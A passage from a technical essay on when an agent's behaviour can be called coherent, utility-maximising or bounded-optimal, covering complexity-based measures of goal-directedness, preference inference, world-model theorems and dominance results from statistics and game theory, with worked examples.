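Grace made a different objection, that a creature isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour. Its actual beliefs and preferences may conflict even if some other set of preferences would have produced the same actions without conflict. If the creature can notice the conflict and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and its behaviour may then change.

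Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week and its user can't attend the classes. The assistant might like agreeing to things, or it might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these differently each time, then it is wasting its user's money by its own standards.

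She also compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to go up a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The difference between the couples is real even though the cars behave identically for now, and we expect the second car to drive off eventually.

Grace thinks that coherence changes how probable various behaviours are, without making any of them impossible. She names two further sources of pressure towards coherence. Whoever designs or selects the agent may want to stop the waste, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She guesses that agents that become coherent will mostly end up with preferences close to their original ones. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one particular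 sequence of trades. If so, very few agents will end up like the twitching robot.

I find the distinction between preferences and behaviour persuasive, but the size of the effect is unknown. AI Impacts notes that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother, sees the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. It acknowledges on the same page that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace observes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no single utility function.

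Avoiding losses also may not require a utility function. Suppose someone prefers either a week in Rome or a week in Oslo with €10 extra to the same trip without it, but can't rank the two cities, even when one trip comes with the €10. They might swap "Rome plus €10" for Oslo, and then Oslo for plain Rome, which leaves them €10 worse off. They can prevent this by ranking the two cities, or by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. The second rule leaves their ranking incomplete, so they still have no utility function. One might object that, although this rule prevents the loss, it is odd to refuse plain Rome because of an option that is no longer available.

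### What carries over to bounded optimality

The two claims differ in what an observer can adjust to fit the behaviour:

| | Maximising expected utility | Being bounded-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer can choose | The utility function | The machine, the environment class and the performance measure |
| Whose standard it is | The agent's own, which the observer infers | One set from outside, which the observer may know |
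| What the agent has to match | Every other agent function | Every other program for its machine |
| A choice that fits any behaviour | Utility 1 for whatever the agent does | A machine that can do nothing else |
| What knowing the machine excludes | Nothing | Every function outside the feasible set |

The left column assumes known probabilities, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. If the agent's beliefs are also unknown, the observer can choose them as well as the utility function, and they work much like the weights $p(E)$ in an environment class.

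Bounded optimality gives the observer more freedom, but its performance measure can be public. Under the last section's scheme of one point for each press on green, $f$ earns half a point on average, whereas pressing on every green earns a full point. So if the agent can run any of the 64 tables, following $f$ is not bounded-optimal. The observer can't reply that the agent wanted to follow $f$, because the definition doesn't refer to what the agent wants. The agent's wants would matter only if the observer claimed that it was optimal by some private measure, which is a different claim.

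Knowing the measure doesn't constrain the choice of machine. An observer can still say that $f$ is wired into the agent, in which case the agent is bounded-optimal with a score of half a point. Shah's argument has no equivalent move, because expected utility maximisation compares an agent with all possible agent functions, including those it can't carry out.

The restriction on which differences may count does carry over, since it limits what the measure can reward, but it has an effect only when the environment is known. When the four sequences of lights could all come up, only a constant utility function over the number of presses made $f$ optimal. If the observer may instead say that the box always shows the same colour twice, then $f$ presses exactly once every time and is optimal for anyone who wants exactly one press. With the six sweet-dropping environments from the last section, a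 measure that distinguished only two outcomes was enough to make $f$ the unique best function.

An action scores higher than its alternative only if it leads to a different outcome and the measure scores the two outcomes differently. An observer who can freely choose either the environment or the measure can therefore decide whether the difference between two actions matters. Both choices have to be restricted, although neither restriction affects the wired machine.

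Grace's argument also loses much of its force here. A designer who finds a better program for the same machine has a reason to install it, which creates pressure towards bounded optimality. But no better program exists for the wired machine, so that pressure is absent. An observer also cannot refute a claim of bounded optimality just by watching an agent improve with practice, because learning from mistakes is part of the agent function, and a slow start may be the best that any program on that machine could do.

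### The same dispute in economics

Economists face a related problem. They often explain a market by assuming that consumers reason imperfectly, and critics object that a standard model, with fully rational consumers, could have produced the same facts. Spiegler (2011), in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, rejects this objection as a test of models of bounded rationality. Using the market with boundedly rational consumers from his 2006 article "The Market for Quacks", he argues that even when a standard model seems at first to reproduce the results, it tends to bring unwarranted "extra baggage".

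A simple market, not taken from his paper, shows how this can happen. A healer sells a remedy that does nothing, and half of all patients recover with or without it. Each patient asks one person who took the remedy and one who didn't, and buys it only if the first recovered and the second did not. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, so a quarter of patients buy. A critic can get the same result with rational patients by assuming that a quarter of them enjoy being treated and will pay for it.

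The two models agree about current sales but differ on how sales respond to the recovery rate and on whether buyers benefit. If the recovery rate rises to 90 per cent, patients who rely on anecdotes buy with probability 0.9 × 0.1, so sales fall to 9 per cent, while patients who enjoy treatment buy as before. The critic's model also implies that buying makes patients better off, so a ban on the remedy would harm them, whereas in the other model they pay and get no benefit. The critic could add that people enjoy treatment less when recovery is common, but the only reason to believe this would be to preserve the model.

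Spiegler concludes that a rationalisation offered as a refutation should carry a heavier burden of proof. He does not say the standard model is always wrong, and people do sometimes pay for the comfort of being treated. He chooses between the models by comparing what each implies beyond the facts that both can fit.

We can apply the same standard to contrived accounts of bounded optimality. An observer who says that $f$ is wired into the agent explains why it earned only half a point, but also commits to the claim that the agent would keep following the same table if the experimenter started paying for presses on red, or paid a thousand times as much. If the agent then changes what it does, the observer has to abandon or replace that machine.

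## Can a general rule exclude contrived machines and environments?

An observer has to experiment on an agent to find out how it responds to a change in pay. A rule that held for every agent would make such experiments unnecessary. The observer could reject descriptions that are complicated or that depend on the exact speed of the hardware, or could call an agent optimal only if it does well at many tasks. Each of these rules excludes some behaviour, but none excludes every wired machine while still judging agents by what their own machines can do.

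### Counting bits

Any description of $M_f$, the machine with $f$ wired into it, contains a complete copy of $f$. A rule could therefore reject descriptions that are not much shorter than the behaviour they explain. The usual measure of length is *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(x)$, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints $x$ in some fixed programming language.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a rule of this kind for utility functions. In a review of Shah's essay, she agreed that "this agent maximises expected utility" is vacuous without further constraints. She took this as a reason to look for the right constraints, because she thinks goal-directed agents are both the main source of danger from AI and the most direct protection against it.

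Her measure compares the length of a goal with the length of the programs that achieve it. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ (starting probabilities for environments) such that every policy $\pi'$ that scores at least as well as $\pi$ satisfies

$$K(\pi') \geq K(U) + D(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is a universal prior like AIXI's, and $D$ measures in bits how far $\zeta$ diverges from $\zeta_0$. A large $g$ means the goal takes far fewer bits to state than to achieve. Shah's utility function gives a $g$ near zero, because $K(U)$ is about as large as $K(\pi)$.

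The term $D$ is too weak to exclude dogmatic priors such as Leike and Hutter's, although Kosoy expected it to exclude them. Take the box whose light comes on twenty times, and toss a coin to fill each of the 2,097,150 rows of its table. Let $\nu$ be an environment where the lights come on as $\zeta_0$ predicts, and where the agent gets the full reward until it first departs from the table and no reward afterwards. Let $\zeta$ give $\nu$ 100 times the weight it gives $\zeta_0$.

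Following the table is then the only optimal policy, so every policy that scores as well takes about two million bits to write down. The utility function is total reward, which has a short description. The divergence is only $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits, because it depends on how much weight $\zeta$ leaves for $\zeta_0$ and not on how complicated $\nu$ is. The coin tosses therefore have a $g$ of about two million. Adding a penalty for the length of $\zeta$ itself prevents this, since any description of $\nu$ has to contain the table.

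Counting only program length also undervalues skill. The program that plays perfect chess by searching every line to the end is very short, so perfect chess gets a $g$ of about zero. Another version of Kosoy's measure also counts the time and memory needed to build the agent and to run it. It takes the logarithm of the times, so searching through all strings of $n$ bits adds about as much to the total as storing $n$ bits. On this version, a program that plays excellent chess in a few seconds a move can score well, because exhaustive search takes a lot of time and a table of all the right moves takes a lot of memory, while the rules of chess require little of either.

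### Goals against mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. A "device" description directly specifies the output for each input. An "agent" description treats the system as mostly taking the best action for some goal. For example, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. Its device description is a huge list of numbers, whereas its agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

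They give the two kinds of description equal prior probabilities and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its last move, and an agent could want only to reach one of the balloons. Each cost in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the triangle's path, so a lower cost means a better explanation.

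| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The method classifies a triangle going in circles as a device, so it does exclude something. But the observer had already excluded contrived goals by allowing only four. Changing the list of goals can change the verdict. For a path that heads for the magenta balloon and then turns towards the green one, the agent description scores 92.14 with a single fixed goal and the device description scores 64.49, where lower is better. If the agent may switch goals, its score drops to 30.30. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott,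 Fox and colleagues, 2024) also requires a known utility function, or a set of candidates, to measure how strongly a system pursues it.

Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every computable device, with shorter programs more probable. A device's program can then contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. For long records of behaviour this difference is negligible. They suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But agents' planning is not penalised, which gives them an unfair advantage, and everything may then look like an agent. They propose correcting this by, for example, counting the length of agents' goals twice. The doubling is only a suggestion, and it could change how the observer classifies a borderline system.

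### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a preference for short descriptions doesn't pick out the sensible explanation of an agent's behavior. They want to infer people's values from their behavior without assuming that people are rational. So they split a policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the observer knows the entire policy and the environment, so more observation can't help.

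Many pairs of planner and reward produce the policy $\pi$. In one, the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward, and the reward is zero for everything. In another, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is Shah's utility function. A third reverses both signs, so the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ does. These pairs are degenerate because they contain no information about the person beyond the policy.

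The proof that these degenerate pairs are also simple has two steps. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so no fitting pair can have a much shorter description than $\pi$. A few short instructions are enough to build each degenerate pair from $\pi$, so each is only slightly longer than $\pi$. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the length of the shortest pair that fits.

Reversing both signs works on any pair, not only the degenerate ones. Someone who buys chocolate every day could like it and be good at getting it, or hate it and be systematically bad at avoiding it. The second explanation is longer by only two negations.

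Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each of a person's biases in detail. For instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this part is informal, but their proof about the degenerate pairs doesn't depend on it. The proof does assume a reasonable programming language, in which the few instructions it relies on are short. Someone could design a language where the true pair has a two-bit name and every other pair is enormously long, but they would have to know the true pair first.

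Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong's conclusion. She conjectured that agents that are sufficiently intelligent by her measure have well-defined goals that an observer could recover, but later said her formal statement of this was probably false.

### How far the planner is a machine

In bounded optimality, a machine and an environment class together make up a planner. Given any performance measure, they determine which program is best and therefore what the agent does:

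$$p_{M,\mathbf{E}}(U) = \text{Agent}(l_{\text{opt}}, M)$$

The planner that ignores the reward corresponds to the wired machine $M_f$, which ignores its program. The planner that maximises Shah's reward corresponds to a machine that can run any program, with a performance measure the observer made up. The perverse planner has no counterpart on a machine with real alternatives, because a bounded-optimal program is never the worst one unless all programs tie. An observer who assumes bounded optimality can therefore attribute the daily chocolate to a hatred of chocolate only if the person's machine can't do anything else. If the performance measure must be public, Shah's reward is excluded too, and only the wired machine remains.

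Armstrong and Mindermann mention that research on bounded agents might recast many biases as the best use of limited computation in an ancestral environment. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice and object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

Their two steps also work for machines. If there are finitely many programs and environments, a description $(M, \mathbf{E}, U)$ is enough to find the best program by trying every program in every environment. So if $f$ is the only optimum, no such description can be much shorter than the shortest program for $f$. A description that combines $M_f$ with a short environment and measure is only slightly longer than that program, so the wired machine is always among the simplest explanations.

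A simplicity rule still has plenty of content, but all of it is about regularity. Suppose an observer may call an agent function bounded-optimal only if it is the unique optimum under a description more than 20 bits shorter than its table. Each description has at most one unique optimum, and there are far fewer short descriptions than tables, so fewer than one in a million tables qualify. A machine wired to press every time has a very short description and passes. An observer who said only "this behaviour follows a short pattern" would exclude nearly the same functions without mentioning optimality.

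This changes if the measure of simplicity also counts computing time. Trying every chess program is a short recipe, but no one could ever carry it out, and a hard-wired table of excellent moves is too big to store. By this measure, "an ordinary computer, human grandmasters, and a point for a win" is therefore a far simpler description than any practicable program for the same play. Simplicity best supports claims of optimality when the problem is easy to state and the behaviour is hard to work out.

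### Constant factors and deadlines

Russell and Subramanian proposed a looser standard than bounded optimality, hoping that it would be more robust and easier to work with. Let $kM$ be a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$, and let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest score that program $l$ gets on $M$ in any environment of size $n$. The program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

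$$V^*(l, kM, n) \geq V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

In other words, a faster computer would make up for the program's shortcomings on all large problems. This extends the way computer scientists compare algorithms. A sorting method counts as optimal if its running time grows no faster than necessary, even if a rival always takes half as long.

A program is *universally* asymptotically bounded-optimal if it meets this standard however the score depends on time. One way to build such a program is to attempt the task with a limit of 1 second, then start again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. If the deadline comes after the first attempt ends, the last finished attempt had more than a quarter of the available time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for the lost time.

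Any of the three mail-sorting boxes can be made optimal by choosing the right deadline. The universal standard removes that freedom by requiring a box to do well at every deadline, though it allows the box a faster computer. On a machine 3.5 times as fast, the seven-second procedure takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7, which no program on the original machine beats at any deadline. The two-second procedure never gives more than 0.2 and the five-second procedure never gives more than 0.5, however fast the machine. The standard excludes both because the seven-second procedure beats them on the original machine whenever the deadline is longer than 7 seconds.

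However, the constants can also be chosen freely, so an observer who sees a program do badly can always say that $k$ is larger than anyone thought, or that the problems so far were smaller than $n_0$. The standard also doesn't exclude a wired machine. All programs on $M_f$ perform equally well at every deadline and problem size, so the condition holds with $k = 1$.

### Competence at many goals

An observer can call an agent optimal after finding just one setting in which it is. Requiring breadth makes this harder, because the agent must do well in every setting on a list. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves how much this requirement can reveal about an agent.

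Their agent lives in one environment with finitely many states. It can get from any state to any other, it always sees the current state, and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ never changes. The agent receives a goal as well as its history, and chooses an action without any randomness. A goal may be to reach some state next or eventually, to do several such things in order, or to do one of several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth up to $n$,

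$$P(\text{success of the agent}) \geq (1 - \delta) \max_{\pi} P(\text{success of } \pi)$$

where the maximum covers all policies whatever and $\delta$ is a failure rate. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

An observer can extract the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose that in some state, pressing a button drops a sweet with a probability of 0.35, which the observer doesn't know. The agent begins by pressing left to bet that at most $k$ of 20 presses of the button will drop a sweet, or right to bet that more than $k$ will. The chance of at most 6 sweets is 0.42, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.60. An optimal agent therefore presses right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. From the switch at 7 out of 20, the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.35.

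For imperfect agents the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.35$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101, this is about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

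Requiring good performance on many goals excludes a lot of behaviour that a single chosen setting would allow. An agent that presses right whatever the goal is optimal for the bet with $k = 0$, but it always fails when $k = 20$, because 21 sweets can't drop in 20 presses. The observer also can't freely choose the environment after seeing the behaviour. Pressing left when $k = 10$ succeeds with probability 0.95 if the chance of a sweet is 0.35, but only 0.12 if the chance is 0.65, where pressing right would succeed with probability 0.88. No agent can do well at this bet in both environments. A single choice is still consistent with many environments, but good performance on all the bets is consistent only with environments close to the true one.

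The range of tasks matters as much as the number. If an agent pursues only goals about the very next state, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. The tasks must also share one environment. Leike and Hutter found that when every computable environment is included, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in at least one.

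The theorem shows less about the agent's internal workings than the paper's title suggests. Since anyone can compute the probabilities from the agent's choices, the agent must contain that information in some form, but Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Still, the result is more than a mathematical fit like the one Shah gave for random behaviour, because the bets recover the actual probabilities, which the agent could not match by accident on every bet.

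*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as $\delta$ is below ½. At ½, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. The proof also needs far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives, such as "the button works $r$ times in a row" or "it fails $s$ times in a row".

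Cifuentes's theorem covers even an agent that can't see anything. The goals concern the hidden states, so the blind agent can pick the better bet at the start, move at random, and succeed without knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the hidden probabilities. He adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

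The assumption about success compares the agent with all policies, including those its machine can't run. This excludes the wired machine, but also agents that do as well as their hardware permits. An agent with no memory can't keep track of which steps in a sequence it has completed, so it fails many deep goals even if it runs the best program available to it. If the maximum were taken over only the feasible set of the agent's own machine, the memoryless agent would be compared with the best it can do. But $M_f$ would then have a failure rate of zero on every goal, because its feasible set contains nothing better than $f$.

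## What is ruled out when the machine is known and the environment is not?

Since no general rule excludes every wired machine, an observer has to find out which machine the agent runs on. If they know the machine but can choose any environment, the claim that the agent is bounded-optimal excludes only the functions that machine can't produce. The claim excludes more if the performance measure and a finite list of environments are also fixed, and the observer can choose only the probabilities $p(E)$.

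Consider a vending robot that has to load its shelves before it sees the weather. Its machine can run three programs, which stock umbrellas, ice cream or newspapers. The two environments are rain and sun, and the measure gives these scores:

| Program | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 1 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 1 |
| Newspapers | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Newspapers are never optimal for a robot that can't tell what the weather will be, even though neither of the other programs beats them in both kinds of weather. If rain has probability $p$, umbrellas score $p$ on average and ice cream scores $1 - p$. One of these is always at least 0.5, which is more than newspapers score. A coin toss between umbrellas and ice cream also beats newspapers, because it averages 0.5 in both rain and sun.

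### The exact condition

A *mixture* picks one program at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and its score in an environment is the average of the programs' scores there, weighted by those probabilities. With finitely many programs and environments, a program is bounded-optimal for some probability distribution over the environments if and only if no mixture scores higher than it does in every environment.

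One half of the proof is short. Suppose a mixture beats program $l$ in every environment. Then it also beats $l$ on average, whatever the probabilities of the environments. The mixture's average score is an average of its programs' scores, so at least one of those programs scores at least as high as the mixture and therefore higher than $l$. Which program does so may depend on the probabilities, but one always exists, so $l$ is never optimal.

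The other half uses a theorem of von Neumann's about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Imagine a critic of $l$ who picks a rival program $l'$ and a defender who picks an environment $E$. Neither knows the other's choice, and both may choose at random. The defender pays the critic the rival's lead over $l$:

$$d(l', E) = V(l', M, E) - V(l, M, E)$$

Von Neumann proved that the highest average payment the critic can guarantee equals the lowest that the defender can hold the critic to:

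$$\max_q \min_E \sum_{l'} q(l')\, d(l', E) \;=\; \min_p \max_{l'} \sum_E p(E)\, d(l', E)$$

Here $q$ is the critic's mixture of programs and $p$ is the defender's distribution over environments. If no mixture beats $l$ in every environment, the left side is zero or less, and so is the right side. There is then a distribution $p$ under which no program has a positive average lead over $l$, which means $l$ is optimal under that $p$.

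Against newspapers, the critic can toss a coin between umbrellas and ice cream, which scores 0.1 more on average in both kinds of weather. If newspapers scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, the coin toss would score 0.1 less than newspapers, and newspapers would be optimal whenever the probability of rain was between 0.4 and 0.6.

The claim of bounded optimality excludes the functions that the machine can't produce and the functions of programs that some mixture of programs beats in every environment. The robot doesn't need to be able to toss a coin, because the mixture is only used to prove that, for every $p$, some program does better.

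Long (2024), in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory*, proves that if any mixture beats a choice in every environment, then so does a mixture of no more choices than there are environments, and that in some cases no smaller mixture works. So if a chess program for Russell and Subramanian's 8-megabyte computer is not optimal against any distribution over ten fixed opponents, a mixture of at most ten other programs is enough to prove it, although those programs could be hard to find among the $2^{2^{26}}$ candidates.

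### Wald, Pearce and unknown beliefs

Statisticians had a version of this result in the 1940s. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered procedures for drawing conclusions from data when the true value of some quantity is unknown. A procedure's *risk* at each possible true value measures the harm from wrong decisions. If we assign probabilities to the possible values, the procedure with the lowest average risk is called the Bayes solution.

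Wald proved, under weak conditions, that if a procedure isn't a Bayes solution for any probabilities, some Bayes solution has no greater risk, whatever the true value of the unknown quantity. A statistician can therefore ignore procedures that aren't Bayes solutions. In the robot's case, the unknown quantity is the weather, the procedures are the programs, and a high score is a low risk.

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what we can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and information. Here the other players' actions take the place of the environments. An action is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do if and only if no mixture of actions does strictly better against everything they might do. Battigalli (2026), in the lecture slides *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls this the Wald–Pearce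 lemma. The result was already known in statistics, and Pearce cited the earlier work.

Wald's statistician chooses the probabilities before choosing a procedure. Pearce's question is closer to that of an observer, who sees what a player does but doesn't know what the player believed. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) extends this question to agents who act several times and learn in between. The observer knows the payoffs, but not the agent's starting beliefs or what it learned along the way.

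One of their examples is a firm that can bet on either of two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait before betting, which multiplies its payoff by $\delta$, a number below 1. If the firm waits, it gets at most $5\delta$. If it tosses a coin and bets at once, it gets 4 on average whichever technology is right. So if $\delta$ is less than 0.8, an observer who sees the firm wait can reject the claim that it acted optimally. If $\delta$ is 0.8 or more, waiting is optimal for a firm that considers both technologies equally likely and expects to find out which is right.

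Their other main example shows why the theorem has to compare whole programs. A chief executive pays 1 to start a project and can then pay 1 more to finish it, for a return of 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. Starting and then abandoning the project loses 1 in both conditions, so never starting would have been better. But the executive may have had good news at the start and bad news later. The program "start, and finish only if the news stays good" can be optimal, and it sometimes abandons the project, so an observer who sees only a run that ends that way can't reject anything.

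A large group of such executives is easier to test. Each one who finishes gains at most 2, and each one who gives up loses 1. If more than two-thirds gave up, starting would lose money on average, so never starting would be better. De Oliveira and Lamba show that two-thirds is the exact limit.

They also prove that a more risk-averse agent's choices are harder to rule out. This matters if the observer knows only that higher takings get a higher score. Suppose the robot's score is the square root of its takings. Umbrellas and ice cream still score 1 or 0, depending on the weather, but newspapers now score about 0.63. This is more than the coin toss scores, so newspapers are optimal when rain and sun are equally likely. If a single program, rather than a mixture, beats another in every environment, it still does so under any measure that gives higher takings a higher score.

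### Strict and weak dominance

A mixture *strictly* dominates a program if it scores higher in every environment. It *weakly* dominates the program if it scores at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one. The theorem above is about strict dominance, so an observer can still defend a program that is only weakly dominated.

Suppose the robot could also stock umbrellas with a few pairs of sunglasses, for a score of 1 in rain and 0.2 in sun. This weakly dominates stocking umbrellas alone. But umbrellas alone are still optimal if rain is certain, because the two programs then tie. To rule out umbrellas alone, the observer must assume that sun has some positive probability, however small.

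If there are finitely many programs and environments, a program is optimal for some distribution that gives *every* environment a positive probability if and only if no mixture of programs weakly dominates it. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) treats strict and weak dominance within one theory and shows that, under certain assumptions, every undominated choice is optimal in some situation.

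Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement because it compares a program with one other program at a time. Newspapers are Pareto optimal, since no other program does at least as well in both kinds of weather, but they aren't optimal for any probability of rain.

*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) proves that for generic payoffs, meaning all but a negligible set of exceptional cases, any action weakly dominated by a mixture is also strictly dominated by one. The difference between weak and strict dominance can still matter for programs, because ties between them are not always coincidences. If the machine can run a mail sorter that handles foreign letters without losing speed or accuracy on domestic ones, that sorter weakly dominates one that jams on foreign letters. The two tie whenever every letter is domestic.

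### Deadlines in the mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter shows how much depends on the list of environments. Its three rules have (quality, seconds) of (0.2, 2), (0.5, 5) and (0.7, 7). Add a fourth rule, (0.4, 6), which is not in their paper. If the deadline is fixed and known, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs just one rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. These are the scores for a sorter that runs a single rule:

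| Deadline | (0.2, 2) | (0.5, 5) | (0.7, 7) | (0.4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 7 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A deadline between two rows gives the same scores as the upper row, and a deadline beyond 7 seconds gives the same scores as the last row. As before, each of the three original rules is optimal for some deadline.

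The fourth rule isn't optimal for any distribution over these deadlines, because a mixture of two other rules strictly dominates it. The mixture runs the two-second rule with probability 0.1 and the five-second rule with probability 0.9, and it scores 0.02 at the shortest deadline and 0.47 at the others. The five-second rule finishes earlier than the fourth rule and gives a better answer, but it does not strictly dominate the fourth rule by itself, because both score 0 when the deadline is 2 seconds. An observer who sees a sorter use the fourth rule can therefore reject the claim that the sorter is boundedly optimal.

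But suppose the observer adds a deadline of 1 second to the list. No rule finishes in time, so all of them score 0, and no mixture can beat the fourth rule there. The fourth rule is then optimal if the deadline is certain to be 1 second. More generally, if a list includes an environment where all programs tie, the theorem for strict dominance excludes none of the functions the machine can produce. Requiring every deadline to have a positive probability excludes the fourth rule again, because the five-second rule weakly dominates it even on the longer list.

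This requirement also excludes some programs that the three original rules alone would not. The sorter can run several rules in sequence, and Russell and Subramanian prove that adding a better rule to the end never lowers its score. A sorter that runs the two-second rule and then the five-second rule does as well as one that stops after 2 seconds, and better if the deadline is 7 seconds or more. So if all four deadlines in the table are possible, stopping after 2 seconds isn't optimal, although it is when the deadline is certain to be 2 seconds.

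### A cost for each second

Now suppose there is no deadline, but each second costs $c$. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest $q - ct$, where $q$ is its quality and $t$ its time in seconds. The three original rules score

$$0.2 - 2c, \qquad 0.5 - 5c, \qquad 0.7 - 7c$$

All three equal zero when $c = 0.1$. The seven-second rule is best when $c$ is lower, and the two-second rule is best when it is higher. The five-second rule is optimal only at $c = 0.1$, where it ties with the others.

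A sorter that runs the two-second rule 40 per cent of the time and the seven-second rule 60 per cent of the time takes 5 seconds on average and has an average quality of 0.5, the same as the five-second rule. If the five-second rule had a quality of 0.45 instead, it would not be optimal whatever the penalty per second, but it would still be the best rule for a deadline of 5 or 6 seconds.

The fourth rule is never optimal here either, since the five-second rule is both faster and better. In general, any rule that is optimal for some cost of time is also optimal for some deadline. No faster rule can give a better answer than the optimal one, because it would then be preferred at that cost, so the optimal rule is the best one that finishes by a deadline equal to its own running time. Allowing any cost therefore rules out every rule that allowing any deadline rules out, and it can rule out more.

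If the cost $c$ varies at random, the optimal rules are the same as for a fixed cost equal to its average, because the average of $q - ct$ depends on $c$ only through its average. An uncertain deadline, by contrast, can make a sequence of rules strictly better than any single rule.

The observer also needs to know everything the machine can do. When the cost is above 0.1, all three rules score below zero, so the two-second rule wins only if the sorter has to read every letter. In their simulation, Russell and Subramanian add a rule that takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin. If rejecting a letter is worth 0, the two-second rule, like the five-second rule, is optimal only at exactly 0.1. If rejecting is worth 0.1, neither rule is ever optimal, because the seven-second rule beats both when the cost is below 0.1 and rejecting beats both when it is 0.1 or more.

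Whether a sorter that takes 5 seconds over each letter can be bounded-optimal depends on which list of environments the observer has accepted. It can be if deadlines can be chosen freely. If costs can be chosen freely instead, it can be only at one exact value, and with a reject bin worth 0.1 it can't be at all. An observer who may switch from costs to deadlines after watching the sorter can rule out only what both lists rule out.

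### Raising the cost

An observer can rule out more behavior with the cost model by watching the same sorter at two different costs per second. If the cost rises, a bounded-optimal sorter can't switch to a slower rule.

To prove this, suppose it chooses a rule with quality $q$ and time $t$ when the cost is $c$, and a rule with quality $q'$ and time $t'$ when the cost is $c' > c$. Each choice must be at least as good as the other at its own cost:

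$$q - ct \geq q' - ct'$$
$$q' - c't' \geq q - c't$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the qualities and leaves

$$(c' - c)(t - t') \geq 0$$

Since $c' - c$ is positive, $t'$ can't be greater than $t$.

For this test, the observer needs to know which of the two costs is higher, but not their values or how accurate the rules are. The test can therefore also work on an unknown machine, provided the machine stays the same. But a sorter that takes 7 seconds whatever the cost will always pass.

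An observer who does know the machine and the costs can exclude more. Rearranging the same two inequalities gives

$$c(t - t') \;\leq\; q - q' \;\leq\; c'(t - t')$$

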